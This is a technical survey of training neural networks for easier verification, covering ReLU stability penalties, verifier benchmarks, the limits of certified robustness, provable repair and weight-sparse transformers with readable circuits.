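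The number of cases a verifier must check in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs, so each unit that becomes stable halves it, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out. Stabilising ten units divides it by 1,024. Unstable ReLUs also slow verifiers that use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is linear programming with some variables restricted to 0 or 1, because these verifiers normally need one such variable per unstable ReLU. *SART* (2026) describes the number of these variables as the most critical limit on complete verification, and tries to reduce it by reformulating the problem.

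### A penalty on units that can switch

The obvious penalty would count the unstable ReLUs, but a count changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute, which they called RS loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The product u·l is positive when the bounds u and l have the same sign and negative when the unit is unstable.

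| Upper bound u | Lower bound l | State of the ReLU | u·l | RS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Always on | 2 | −0.995 |
| 1 | −1 | Unstable | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | Unstable | −4 | 0.995 |

A unit that is always off, with bounds −2 and −1, also scores −0.995. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving both bounds above zero or both below it.

The formula's slope is steepest when u·l is −1 and about a hundred times smaller when u·l is −4, so it does little to stabilize very unstable units. It also gives a unit with bounds 0.1 and −0.1 a score of −0.757, almost the same as the −0.762 for a stable unit whose lower bound has just reached zero, although the verifier may still have to branch on the first unit.

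*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead penalises a unit's "distance to stability", based on the smaller of u and |l|. This distance is 1 and 2 for the two unstable units in the table, and its slope does not shrink as the distance grows. The paper's networks replace slow calculations inside larger optimisation problems, so solving those problems quickly and exactly is useful even when robustness is not the goal.

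Computing u and l exactly during training would take too long, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic. This identifies every unstable ReLU but also penalises some stable ones. In the third layer of one MNIST network, the exact verifier found an average of 32 unstable units per image, while interval arithmetic flagged 70. An improved version, which substitutes units that are always on into the next layer before computing the bounds, flagged 43. It also gives exactly 4 for the toy network whose output is always 4. However, it needs more memory and training time.

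### What the 2018 experiments gained and lost

Xiao and colleagues added their changes one at a time to a small MNIST network with about 4,800 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. Each row below includes all the changes above it.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs per image | Solving time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
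| Deleting small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| Replacing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with an hour for each instead of 120 seconds. L1 regularisation, the penalty on large weights, adds up the weights' absolute values and drives many weights towards zero. The next step deletes those below 0.001.

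Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from these two steps to sparse matrices, which leave fewer variables in the verifier's equations. But L1 regularisation also removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs, so its result doesn't show how much of the speedup came from sparsity. Deleting small weights hardly changed the number of unstable ReLUs but nearly halved the solving time, so sparsity seems to help in its own right.

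They then compared networks trained with and without RS loss in five settings, applying the other changes to both. Each entry gives the figure without RS loss, then with it.

| Setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Withstood PGD (%) | Proved robust (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Solving speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 95.12 → 95.13 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 278 → 101 | 13× |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 93.14 → 93.14 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 198 → 108 | 8× |
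| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 91.64 → 92.05 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 161 → 102 | 4× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 51.58 → 49.92 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 360 → 234 | 1.6× |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 31.28 → 26.78 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 666 → 54 | 3.7× |

On MNIST, solving became 4 to 13 times faster, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. A heavier penalty at ε = 0.1 made solving 65 times faster than no penalty and lowered accuracy by 1 point. CIFAR-10 networks lost 3.5 and 10.2 points and sped up less. These speedups exclude the time spent setting up each problem, including computing the bounds. With setup included, verification was only 2.4 to 3 times faster on MNIST, and 1.3 and 2.6 times faster on CIFAR-10.

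The last row shows how checkability and robustness can move in opposite directions. Before the penalty, the true share of robust images was between the 7.09% proved robust and the 31.28% that withstood PGD. Afterwards, the range narrowed to between 20.27% and 22.74%, because the verifier proved more of the images robust or found counterexamples for them. We know the second network's robustness much more precisely, but it may well be less robust than the first.

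The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully determine how long solving takes. With RS loss, the MNIST networks for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 both had about 101 unstable ReLUs per image, but solving took more than five times as long for ε = 0.3. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some problems with few unstable ReLUs were still slow, but did not determine why.

These figures all come from small networks and a 2018 verifier that ran on CPUs. Even at the time, a certified training method from Wong and colleagues did better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 68.28% clean and 53.89% certified accuracy. Current certified networks reach about 80% and 64%.

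### Why a stable network is almost linear

RS loss uses the same kind of interval bounds as certified training, but only to determine which side of zero each unit is on. It doesn't measure whether the prediction is correct, and a low RS loss certifies nothing, so robustness has to come from the adversarial training alongside it. But the method isn't tied to one relaxation or one property. Having fewer unstable units should help any exact verifier that branches on them, and it also tightens the bounds from relaxed methods, whose errors come mainly from unstable ReLUs.

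If every ReLU is stable throughout the ε-ball, the network is exactly linear there. Each margin between the correct class and a wrong one has the form w·x′ + b, and its lowest value in the ball is

(margin at x) − ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

If no ReLU can switch near an image, the network is linear there, and the verifier only has to evaluate one linear formula. Every unstable ReLU adds a possible bend, and these bends let the network fit a complicated boundary close to the image. In the MNIST network trained with RS loss at ε = 0.1, only about 2% of the ReLUs could still switch near a typical image, which seems to be enough for digits. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs, which would be consistent with the larger drops in performance on that dataset.

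Keeping a ReLU stable restricts it only locally, since it can be on around one image and off around another, so the network as a whole remains far from linear. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examined which units stay stable across many verification questions, in networks from six training methods. In most cases, the share of stable units in the first layer dropped quickly as the researchers required stability on more of the questions. A unit that is on for every image is a linear function, and one that is off for every image outputs zero. Xiao and colleagues used this when they replaced ReLUs that were on for fewer than 10% of the training images with zero, and those that were off for fewer than 10% with linear functions.

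### Comparing activations instead of bounds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid computing bounds during training. For each image x, a PGD-style search looks for a point x′ in the ε-ball where the network's activations differ most from those at x. The loss is

(cross-entropy on x) − β · (similarity between x and x′).

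The similarity term compares the two lists of numbers entering the ReLUs at each layer. It adds up their cosine similarities, giving smaller layers more weight, and subtracts the KL divergence between the outputs. This is only a proxy for stability. For example, the lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the second ReLU switches from on to off.

Stricter training usually lowers accuracy, so Liu and colleagues tuned the methods to similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They tested each network on 200 images using α,β-CROWN with a 180-second limit. In the table, "Consistency" is their method, and all figures are percentages.

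| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Withstood PGD | Proved robust | Stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.17 million weights) | Ordinary | 77.6 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| | RS loss | 75.0 | 26.4 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| | Consistency | 75.0 | 56.1 | 33.0 | 46.3 |
| | RS loss | 69.3 | 56.7 | 44.5 | 60.9 |
| | Consistency | 69.0 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 77.6 |
| Large (2.5 million weights) | Ordinary | 84.2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
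| | Consistency | 83.3 | 61.0 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| | RS loss | 78.0 | 61.2 | 2.5 | 21.9 |
| | Consistency | 77.0 | 66.7 | 25.6 | 80.1 |

At about 69% clean accuracy, the two methods differ by only three proofs. The gap at 75% is much larger, but part of it reflects the RS network's lower robustness, as it withstood PGD on less than half as many images. The most convincing gain is in the large network, where the consistency method yielded robustness proofs for 51 images and RS loss for 5, though clean accuracy was 1 point lower with the consistency method.

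However, the RS baseline may be weak. In a separate MNIST test at ε = 0.3, only 1.4% of the ReLUs in Liu and colleagues' RS network were stable, compared with about 98% in the original RS network, which had a very similar architecture. Different ways of computing bounds could explain some of this gap, but Liu and colleagues may also have left out the sparsity steps that had a large effect in the 2018 experiments.

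More stability doesn't always produce more proofs. Raising β from 0 to 3 on the small network lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 70% and increased the proved share of 50 test questions from 0% to 34%. Raising β to 9 lowered accuracy by another 4 points and halved the average verification time, but the proved share stayed at about a third. On a large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, more than half of the roughly 48,000 ReLUs were stable, but more than 22,000 were still unstable, and the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any image within 120 seconds.

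Certified training can stabilise even more units. In a small comparison on CIFAR-10, 87.6% of ReLUs were stable in a SABR network and 79.6% in a consistency network. However, the consistency network had slightly higher clean accuracy and two more proofs out of 50.

### Verifiers that find stability themselves

Retraining changes the network, so the resulting proof doesn't apply to the original. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises this objection and instead looks for stable units during the verifier's search. A ReLU that is unstable over the whole ε-ball may be stable in part of it, as in the example with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a verifier that detects this can skip many branches.

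α,β-CROWN now does something similar with the Clip-and-Verify method, which discards parts of a subproblem that it has already ruled out and tightens the bounds on hidden units. On networks that certify the stability of a control system, this reduced both the size of the search and the running time by more than half, according to the tool's developers in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues.

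*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives some evidence of how much branching helps. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, both use branch-and-bound, and they proved 1,982 and 1,947 properties in the regular track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes CROWN bounds but never branches, proved 544. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

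The competition also included a benchmark that reverses stability training. A program called Relusplitter takes a network and makes some of its stable units unstable without changing what the network computes. This is possible because, for any number c,

z = ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c.

Two units that switch at c can replace one that always passes z through without changing the function, but they make the proof harder.

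Proof time still matters, even with better verifiers. The competition's benchmark of certified networks includes a CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy, better on both measures than any of the certified networks discussed above for that radius. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of the test images. A wider version had higher clean accuracy, 85.37%, but certified accuracy fell to 60.28% and timeouts rose to 14.33%. If the wider network is robust on most of the images that timed out, it is the better one, and a mild stability penalty might let the verifier prove that robustness. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images timed out, so faster proofs could add very little certified accuracy.

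## Behaviour that a certificate does not cover

A robustness certificate guarantees that a network gives the same label to every input in an ε-ball, so the network can still be wrong there if some of those inputs deserve a different label. It can also be wrong on any input outside the ball. The running program can differ from the verified mathematics too. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark of rounding errors on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

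### Images that deserve a new label

Certified training treats every change in the network's label inside the ball as a mistake, which makes sense only if no allowed perturbation changes what the picture shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when this assumption fails. If someone alters a 3 until people read it as a 5, but the network still answers 3, the altered image is an invariance example. In the more familiar sensitivity example, the network changes its answer even though the picture still shows the same thing.

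A network that labels every image "3" has no sensitivity examples, but it mislabels every picture of another digit. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, an MNIST classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. The rounding removes most small perturbations, so the classifier is very robust. However, a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people can become identical after rounding, and the classifier then has to give them the same label.

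Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trace the problem to the way researchers measure distance. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. Simple distances between pixels are misaligned. In one of their examples, two edits to a photograph of a goldfinch produce images equally far from the original. One edit adds random noise and leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise, while the other replaces the bird with a pineapple.

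Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different human label. With a misaligned distance, one image at distance ε* can show something else while another image further away still shows the same thing as x. No single radius ε then rules out mistakes on both images. If ε is below ε*, the network may misclassify the more distant image, and if ε is above ε*, a network certified on x must misclassify the nearer one.

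A perfectly aligned distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a classifier could store one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the closest example. It would never make a mistake, because the example from the image's own class is always the closest. A perfect classifier also yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images of the same class and 1 otherwise. The proof does not show whether some small radius is safe for nearly all the images people care about.

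### How often people disagreed with a certified network

To test this on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues altered images to look like a different digit while staying inside the ε-ball. For each of 100 test images, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find a close match, then changed each pixel of the test image by at most ε to bring it closer to that match. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor, with the same limit. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of its labels agreed on a new digit.

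At ε = 0.3, this happened for 21% of the automated images and 26% of the hand-made ones. At ε = 0.4, it happened for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, which Zhang and colleagues had trained with CROWN-IBP. Its labels matched the human labels on about 60% of the automated images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and 12% of the hand-made ones. Yet it gave 96% of the automated images their original MNIST label.

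The 96% is expected from the proof, because a certified network gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. It disagrees with people on almost exactly the share of images they relabelled. Any other network with certificates for the same images would make the same mistakes, however its developers trained it. The result therefore counts against the radius of 0.4 and against measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel, but it does not invalidate the proof.

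A limit of 0.4 also seems too large, because a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which removes four fifths of the contrast. At 0.5, every image can be changed to the same uniform grey, so no network can be robust on images of two different digits.

The problem is smaller at ε = 0.3, the usual large radius for MNIST, but it remains. If the 50 hand-made images are representative, 26% of digits have an image in their ball that people read as another digit. A network that certifies 93% of all digits, as the best ones now do, must then be wrong somewhere in the balls of at least 19% of all digits. The certified accuracies of CTBENCH's newer networks don't show whether this problem has been solved, because they use the original labels.

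For colour photographs, there is less evidence and the usual radii are smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Certified networks for CIFAR-10 use radii of 2/255 or 8/255, so these findings mostly matter to researchers who want to increase ε. A change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, so some images may be more fragile.

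### Whether robust training makes it worse

Tramèr and colleagues compared several networks on invariance examples, using altered images that people had relabelled. Every robust network agreed with the new labels less often than the ordinary network did. At ε = 0.3, the ordinary network agreed 33% of the time, and a network trained on PGD attacks of that size never agreed. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. The samples are small.

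They also trained a series of networks on PGD attacks of increasing size, and agreement with people fell as the training ε grew. Some of this harm occurred outside the region used in training. A network trained at ε = 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more, where it had hardly any robustness to compensate. These networks had no certificates, so the experiment doesn't measure certified training directly, but it is some of the clearest evidence that training for good behaviour in one region can make behaviour worse outside it.

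Tramèr and colleagues attribute such networks' good results on the ordinary test set to clues in the data that are very robust but only happen to predict the label. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5, for example, presumably has little to do with whether a shape is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and it survives perturbations of 0.4. Training for a large ε pushes a network towards such clues, and the test set doesn't reveal the problem because its digits are centred just as neatly. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

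### Other distances and larger radii

A certificate for one distance measure carries over only partly to others, to an extent that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) derive in *Position*. An MNIST certificate that allows each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.1 covers an image in which all 784 pixels have changed by 0.1, a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, but not one in which a single pixel has changed by 0.11. Against an attacker limited by Euclidean distance, it therefore guarantees robustness only up to a distance of 0.1.

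In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, an MNIST network trained on PGD attacks at ε = 0.3 had 92% accuracy under such attacks, but 0% when the attack could change any 25 pixels by any amount. A network trained for Euclidean perturbations of size 2 had 40% accuracy under the 25-pixel attack and 1% under the ε = 0.3 attack.

Robustness also fell off quickly just outside the training radius. The table shows accuracy under attack for four more PGD-trained MNIST networks.

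| ε in training | Attack at ε = 0.3 | Attack at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

None of these networks had certificates either, and certified ones might lose their robustness more gradually. Developers who take the table at face value may train for a larger ε than they need, which produces more invariance examples.

### Fog, brightness and unfamiliar data

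Lighting, weather and camera defects change images in ways that small perturbations don't cover. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states, in a chapter first published in 2020, that training against small perturbations does not give similar robustness to natural variation of this kind. More recent measurements on certified networks are more favourable.

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues tested their certified MNIST networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption that leave the digits readable. The networks had not seen these corruptions in training. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. Certified training improved on ordinary training for every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training also failed to improve on it. Certified training helped a lot on images reduced to their edges,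 while adversarial training did better on images with an added stripe.

Mao and colleagues also report that certified training either greatly helps or clearly hurts, depending on the corruption. It tended to hurt on corruptions where adversarial training didn't help either, so they suspect that resistance to some corruptions conflicts with adversarial robustness. The training radius made little difference in most cases. The networks with the highest certified accuracy didn't do consistently better on corrupted images, so certified accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour in fog or glare.

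They report similar results on CIFAR-10, but the score is harder to interpret because it does not reflect the loss of clean accuracy. Suppose a certified network classifies 55% of clean images and 50% of corrupted ones correctly, while an ordinary network manages 91% and 73%. The certified network scores 0.91 and the ordinary one 0.80, although the ordinary network is right far more often on both kinds of image. On MNIST, clean accuracy differs by only about a point, so this problem hardly matters and the improvement is probably real.

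Certificates may also become rarer on unfamiliar data. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) treats this as a weakness of existing methods, attributes it to misleading correlations in the training data, and proposes learning the causes of a label instead.

Certification results can differ even on new images from the same source. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, varying only the random seed within each group. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network. The MNIST networks had nearly identical clean accuracy, but the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. MNIST networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For the Mars networks, the correlation fell as low as 0.311.

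Le and Cao conclude that picking a lucky seed is unsafe, which seems right for the networks they tested. But they used ordinary training, and Kaulen and colleagues found far less variation between runs with certified training. The Mars networks also differed by only about 6 points at most radii, and each half had only 50 images, so chance could explain much of the weak correlation.

### Repairing a network and counting the damage

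Researchers who work on provable repair measure what happens outside the checked region as a matter of routine. They start with a finished network that makes known mistakes, and change its weights so that it provably behaves correctly on a chosen set of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, then test the result on two further sets. One contains similar inputs, to see whether the repair generalises. The other contains dissimilar inputs, on which they calculate

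drawdown = (accuracy before the repair) − (accuracy after the repair).

Repair is difficult because a weight in a ReLU network does two jobs. It affects the value that a unit passes on, and also whether the unit is on at all. For positive inputs, one of their toy networks computes

−ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

which is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repaired outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. If no unit switched, it would be enough to raise the weight on x to 1.6 in the first ReLU and to about 2.13 in the second, which would give −0.8 and −0.2. But the larger weight turns the second ReLU on at x = 0.5, so the output there is −0.73 and the repair fails.

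Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy decides which units are on, and the repaired copy computes the values. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, so linear programming can find the smallest change to that layer that makes the repair, or prove that none exists. The method can also repair infinitely many inputs, such as all the images on the line between a clean digit and a foggy version of it. The line divides into a finite number of pieces on which the network is linear, so it is enough to repair the ends of each piece.

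The researchers tested repair on an image classifier that was 93.6% accurate on nine ImageNet classes but only 18.6% accurate on a set of unusually difficult photographs. Repairing the classifier on between 100 and 752 of these photographs lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 1.1 to 5.3 points. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the photographs, lowered it by 8.2 to 15.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours repair, because the researchers report results for the layer where repair reduced accuracy on ordinary images the least. The test set also had only about 500 images.

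On foggy MNIST digits, the difference was smaller. Repairing one layer for 100 lines lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points and raised it on other foggy digits by 42.9 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings lowered accuracy on clean digits by 3.2 points and raised it on foggy ones by 60.0, but gave no proof.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the second copy by adding constraints that keep the units in suitable states at the repaired points. Drawdown ranged from slightly negative, meaning that accuracy improved, to very large. A repair of ResNet152, a large image classifier, lowered accuracy by 1.33 points. In a small MNIST network with GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models, repairing one image lowered accuracy by 0.05 points and repairing 100 lowered it by 42.

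They also repaired one of the aircraft networks from *Reluplex*. Fixing 24 small boxes of inputs that contained safety violations took under a minute and also removed every violation in a separate test set. But about 1.7 million of roughly 284 million inputs that had been safe before the repair (0.60%) now violated a safety property. The researchers then repaired the network over the whole valid input space for all five properties, which took 102 seconds and ruled out new violations of those properties. They don't report how much the network's other advice changed.

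Since 2024, researchers have retested drawdown with proofs over entire ε-balls. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) repaired SABR-trained networks to be provably robust on 50 foggy images. Their method bounds the outputs with linear constraints on the new weights. They compared it with methods that keep training the network until a verifier certifies all 50 images. The table gives percent accuracy on the full, fog-free test sets.

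| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 79.24 | 75.77 | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| Linear-programming repair | 75.25 | 71.45 | 28.16 | 16.80 |
| Further SABR training | 57.10 | 52.72 | 20.24 | 13.38 |
| Training with a penalty for violations | 73.59 | 70.42 | 22.83 | 15.06 |

Every method except the 2023 one certified all 50 foggy images, although the penalty method certified only 47 on Tiny ImageNet before it ran out of time. Further SABR training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 points. Even the gentler repair, which gained certificates for 50 foggy images, lost them for about 430 of the 10,000 test images. The 2023 method hardly changed clean accuracy, but it certified only 5 of the 50 foggy images.

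Low drawdown is easy to achieve without generalisation. A program that stores the repaired inputs and looks up their answers has no drawdown, but it doesn't generalise to similar inputs. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports successful repairs with 0% drawdown and significant generalisation to new attacks. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extends provable edits to a network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to each input, and tests the method on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

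Limiting how many parameters a repair changes doesn't guarantee that the network's other behaviour stays the same. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines repair as changing at most k weights or biases so that the network satisfies a property, and says that a patch must be small enough to preserve the rest of the safety case. But changing a single bias in the last layer shifts an output for every possible input, so developers have to test or verify the other behaviour again.

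### What a narrow guarantee is worth

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make models secure and may instead provide "security theater". Their main point is that a certificate doesn't show that a label is correct. Researchers know the true labels of their test images, so they can count a certificate only when the model's answer is correct. Those labels aren't available in deployment, so if an attacker has already pushed an image well into the wrong class, a verifier may certify the wrong label. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to them.

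They also accept the reply that a partial guarantee still improves security. But they argue that a company that believes it has a guarantee may neglect its other defences, and that customers may not realise how little the guarantee covers.

Even a narrow guarantee seems useful against small changes to an image. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and a verifier certifies that the network gives the same label to every image within ε of the one it receives. The original image is within that distance, so the attack did not change the label. If the label is wrong, it was already wrong before the attack. This reasoning fails if the attacker can change the image by more than ε, rotate it or cover part of it.

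A certificate is therefore only as useful as the match between its region and property and the actual risk. That match is unusually good for the fully repaired aircraft network, because its safety properties specify what the system must not do and the proof covers every valid input to which they apply. An image classifier on a public road has no comparable list of valid inputs, and its certificates cover only small changes to pictures that someone has already checked.

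## Sparse weights for readable circuits

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, relies on researchers to check a network by reading its algorithm from the weights, whereas a proof tool can certify a network that nobody understands. Training can help researchers by leaving them less to read. Xiao and colleagues deleted the smallest weights of an MNIST classifier to make proofs faster. To make language models readable, researchers have gone much further and trained some in which about 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero.

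### Why dense networks are hard to read

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each position in the list is a channel. The layers run in sequence, each reading from the channels and adding its results back. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately, using units called neurons. At the end, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

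In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that this comes from superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or channels by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

Suppose a network has two channels for three concepts. It can give the concepts the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A later unit can detect the first concept by reading the first channel, which is 1 when that concept is present and −0.5 when one of the others is. A ReLU then turns the −0.5 into 0. This works perfectly if only one concept is present at a time. If two are present, each registers at half strength, which may matter little if that rarely happens.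 But a researcher looking at the first channel sees it respond to all three concepts.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes superposition as the idea that dense models approximate a much larger, untangled sparse network. If so, developers could try to train the sparse network directly.

The more common approach is to interpret a model after training it. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao and colleagues object that circuits found this way may partly reflect the chosen dictionary rather than the model. Dense models may also be easier to read than the superposition hypothesis suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely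 with ordinary MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

An early attempt to reduce superposition through training showed how it can survive out of sight. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLPs with one that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(u) = u · softmax(u).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, so inputs of 4 and 1 become outputs of 3.81 and 0.05. This increased the share of neurons that people could readily understand, with little or no loss in performance. But the suppressed neurons still carried many concepts at low strength, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a later normalisation step, which rescales activations, could amplify them again. Elhage and colleagues warned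 that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others, making those even harder to read.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues constrained the weights directly. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Python code. Most had eight layers and 2,048 channels. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix, by absolute value, to zero. They still updated every weight, so a zeroed weight could become nonzero again if an update made it large enough.

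The number of nonzero weights fell steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The researchers also limited activations, though much less severely, by keeping only the largest quarter of them at several points in each layer. This helped, but stricter limits worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

Because the number of nonzero weights is fixed, a wider network has fewer connections per neuron, which discourages it from spreading one concept over many channels. One part of the model stayed dense: a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. The table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

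### Measuring how readable a network is

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the right choice depends on whether an earlier line defined a variable as a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the network that can still do it. The program treats the network as a graph. Its nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The program gives each node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

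task loss + k · (number of nodes left on),

where k sets how much the size of the circuit counts. Switching a node off means mean ablation, which freezes its activation at its average over the training data.

The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The interpretability score is the average number of edges left at that loss across the 20 tasks. Good settings for the pruning program were hard to find, so the researchers ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

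Circuit size is only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit, so the researchers also studied three circuits by hand, spending about one working day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For example, if the code so far contains an opening bracket and a quotation mark, followed by some text, the model has to choose the closing quotation mark.

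In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, and its activation is positive for both single and double marks. A second neuron classifies the mark, and its activation is positive for double marks and negative for single marks.

A later attention head passes this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token so far, and averages the tokens' "values", giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In this head, the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query is a positive constant, so the opening quotation mark gets the most weight. For example, if the opening mark gets 90% of the weight, its value is +1 for a double mark or −1 for a single one, and all other values are 0, the head outputs +0.9 or −0.9 respectively. A positive output makes a double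 closing mark more likely, and a negative output makes a single one more likely.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think there are few enough edges that someone could have found the circuit by following them, without examples of the task. But the other 32 edges may matter on other inputs, so the circuit doesn't explain everything these components do.

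### What readable circuits cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in its training data. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. They were also necessary for the tasks, since ablating only their nodes severely damaged performance.

In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and a lower loss, partly because its connections can go in more places. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

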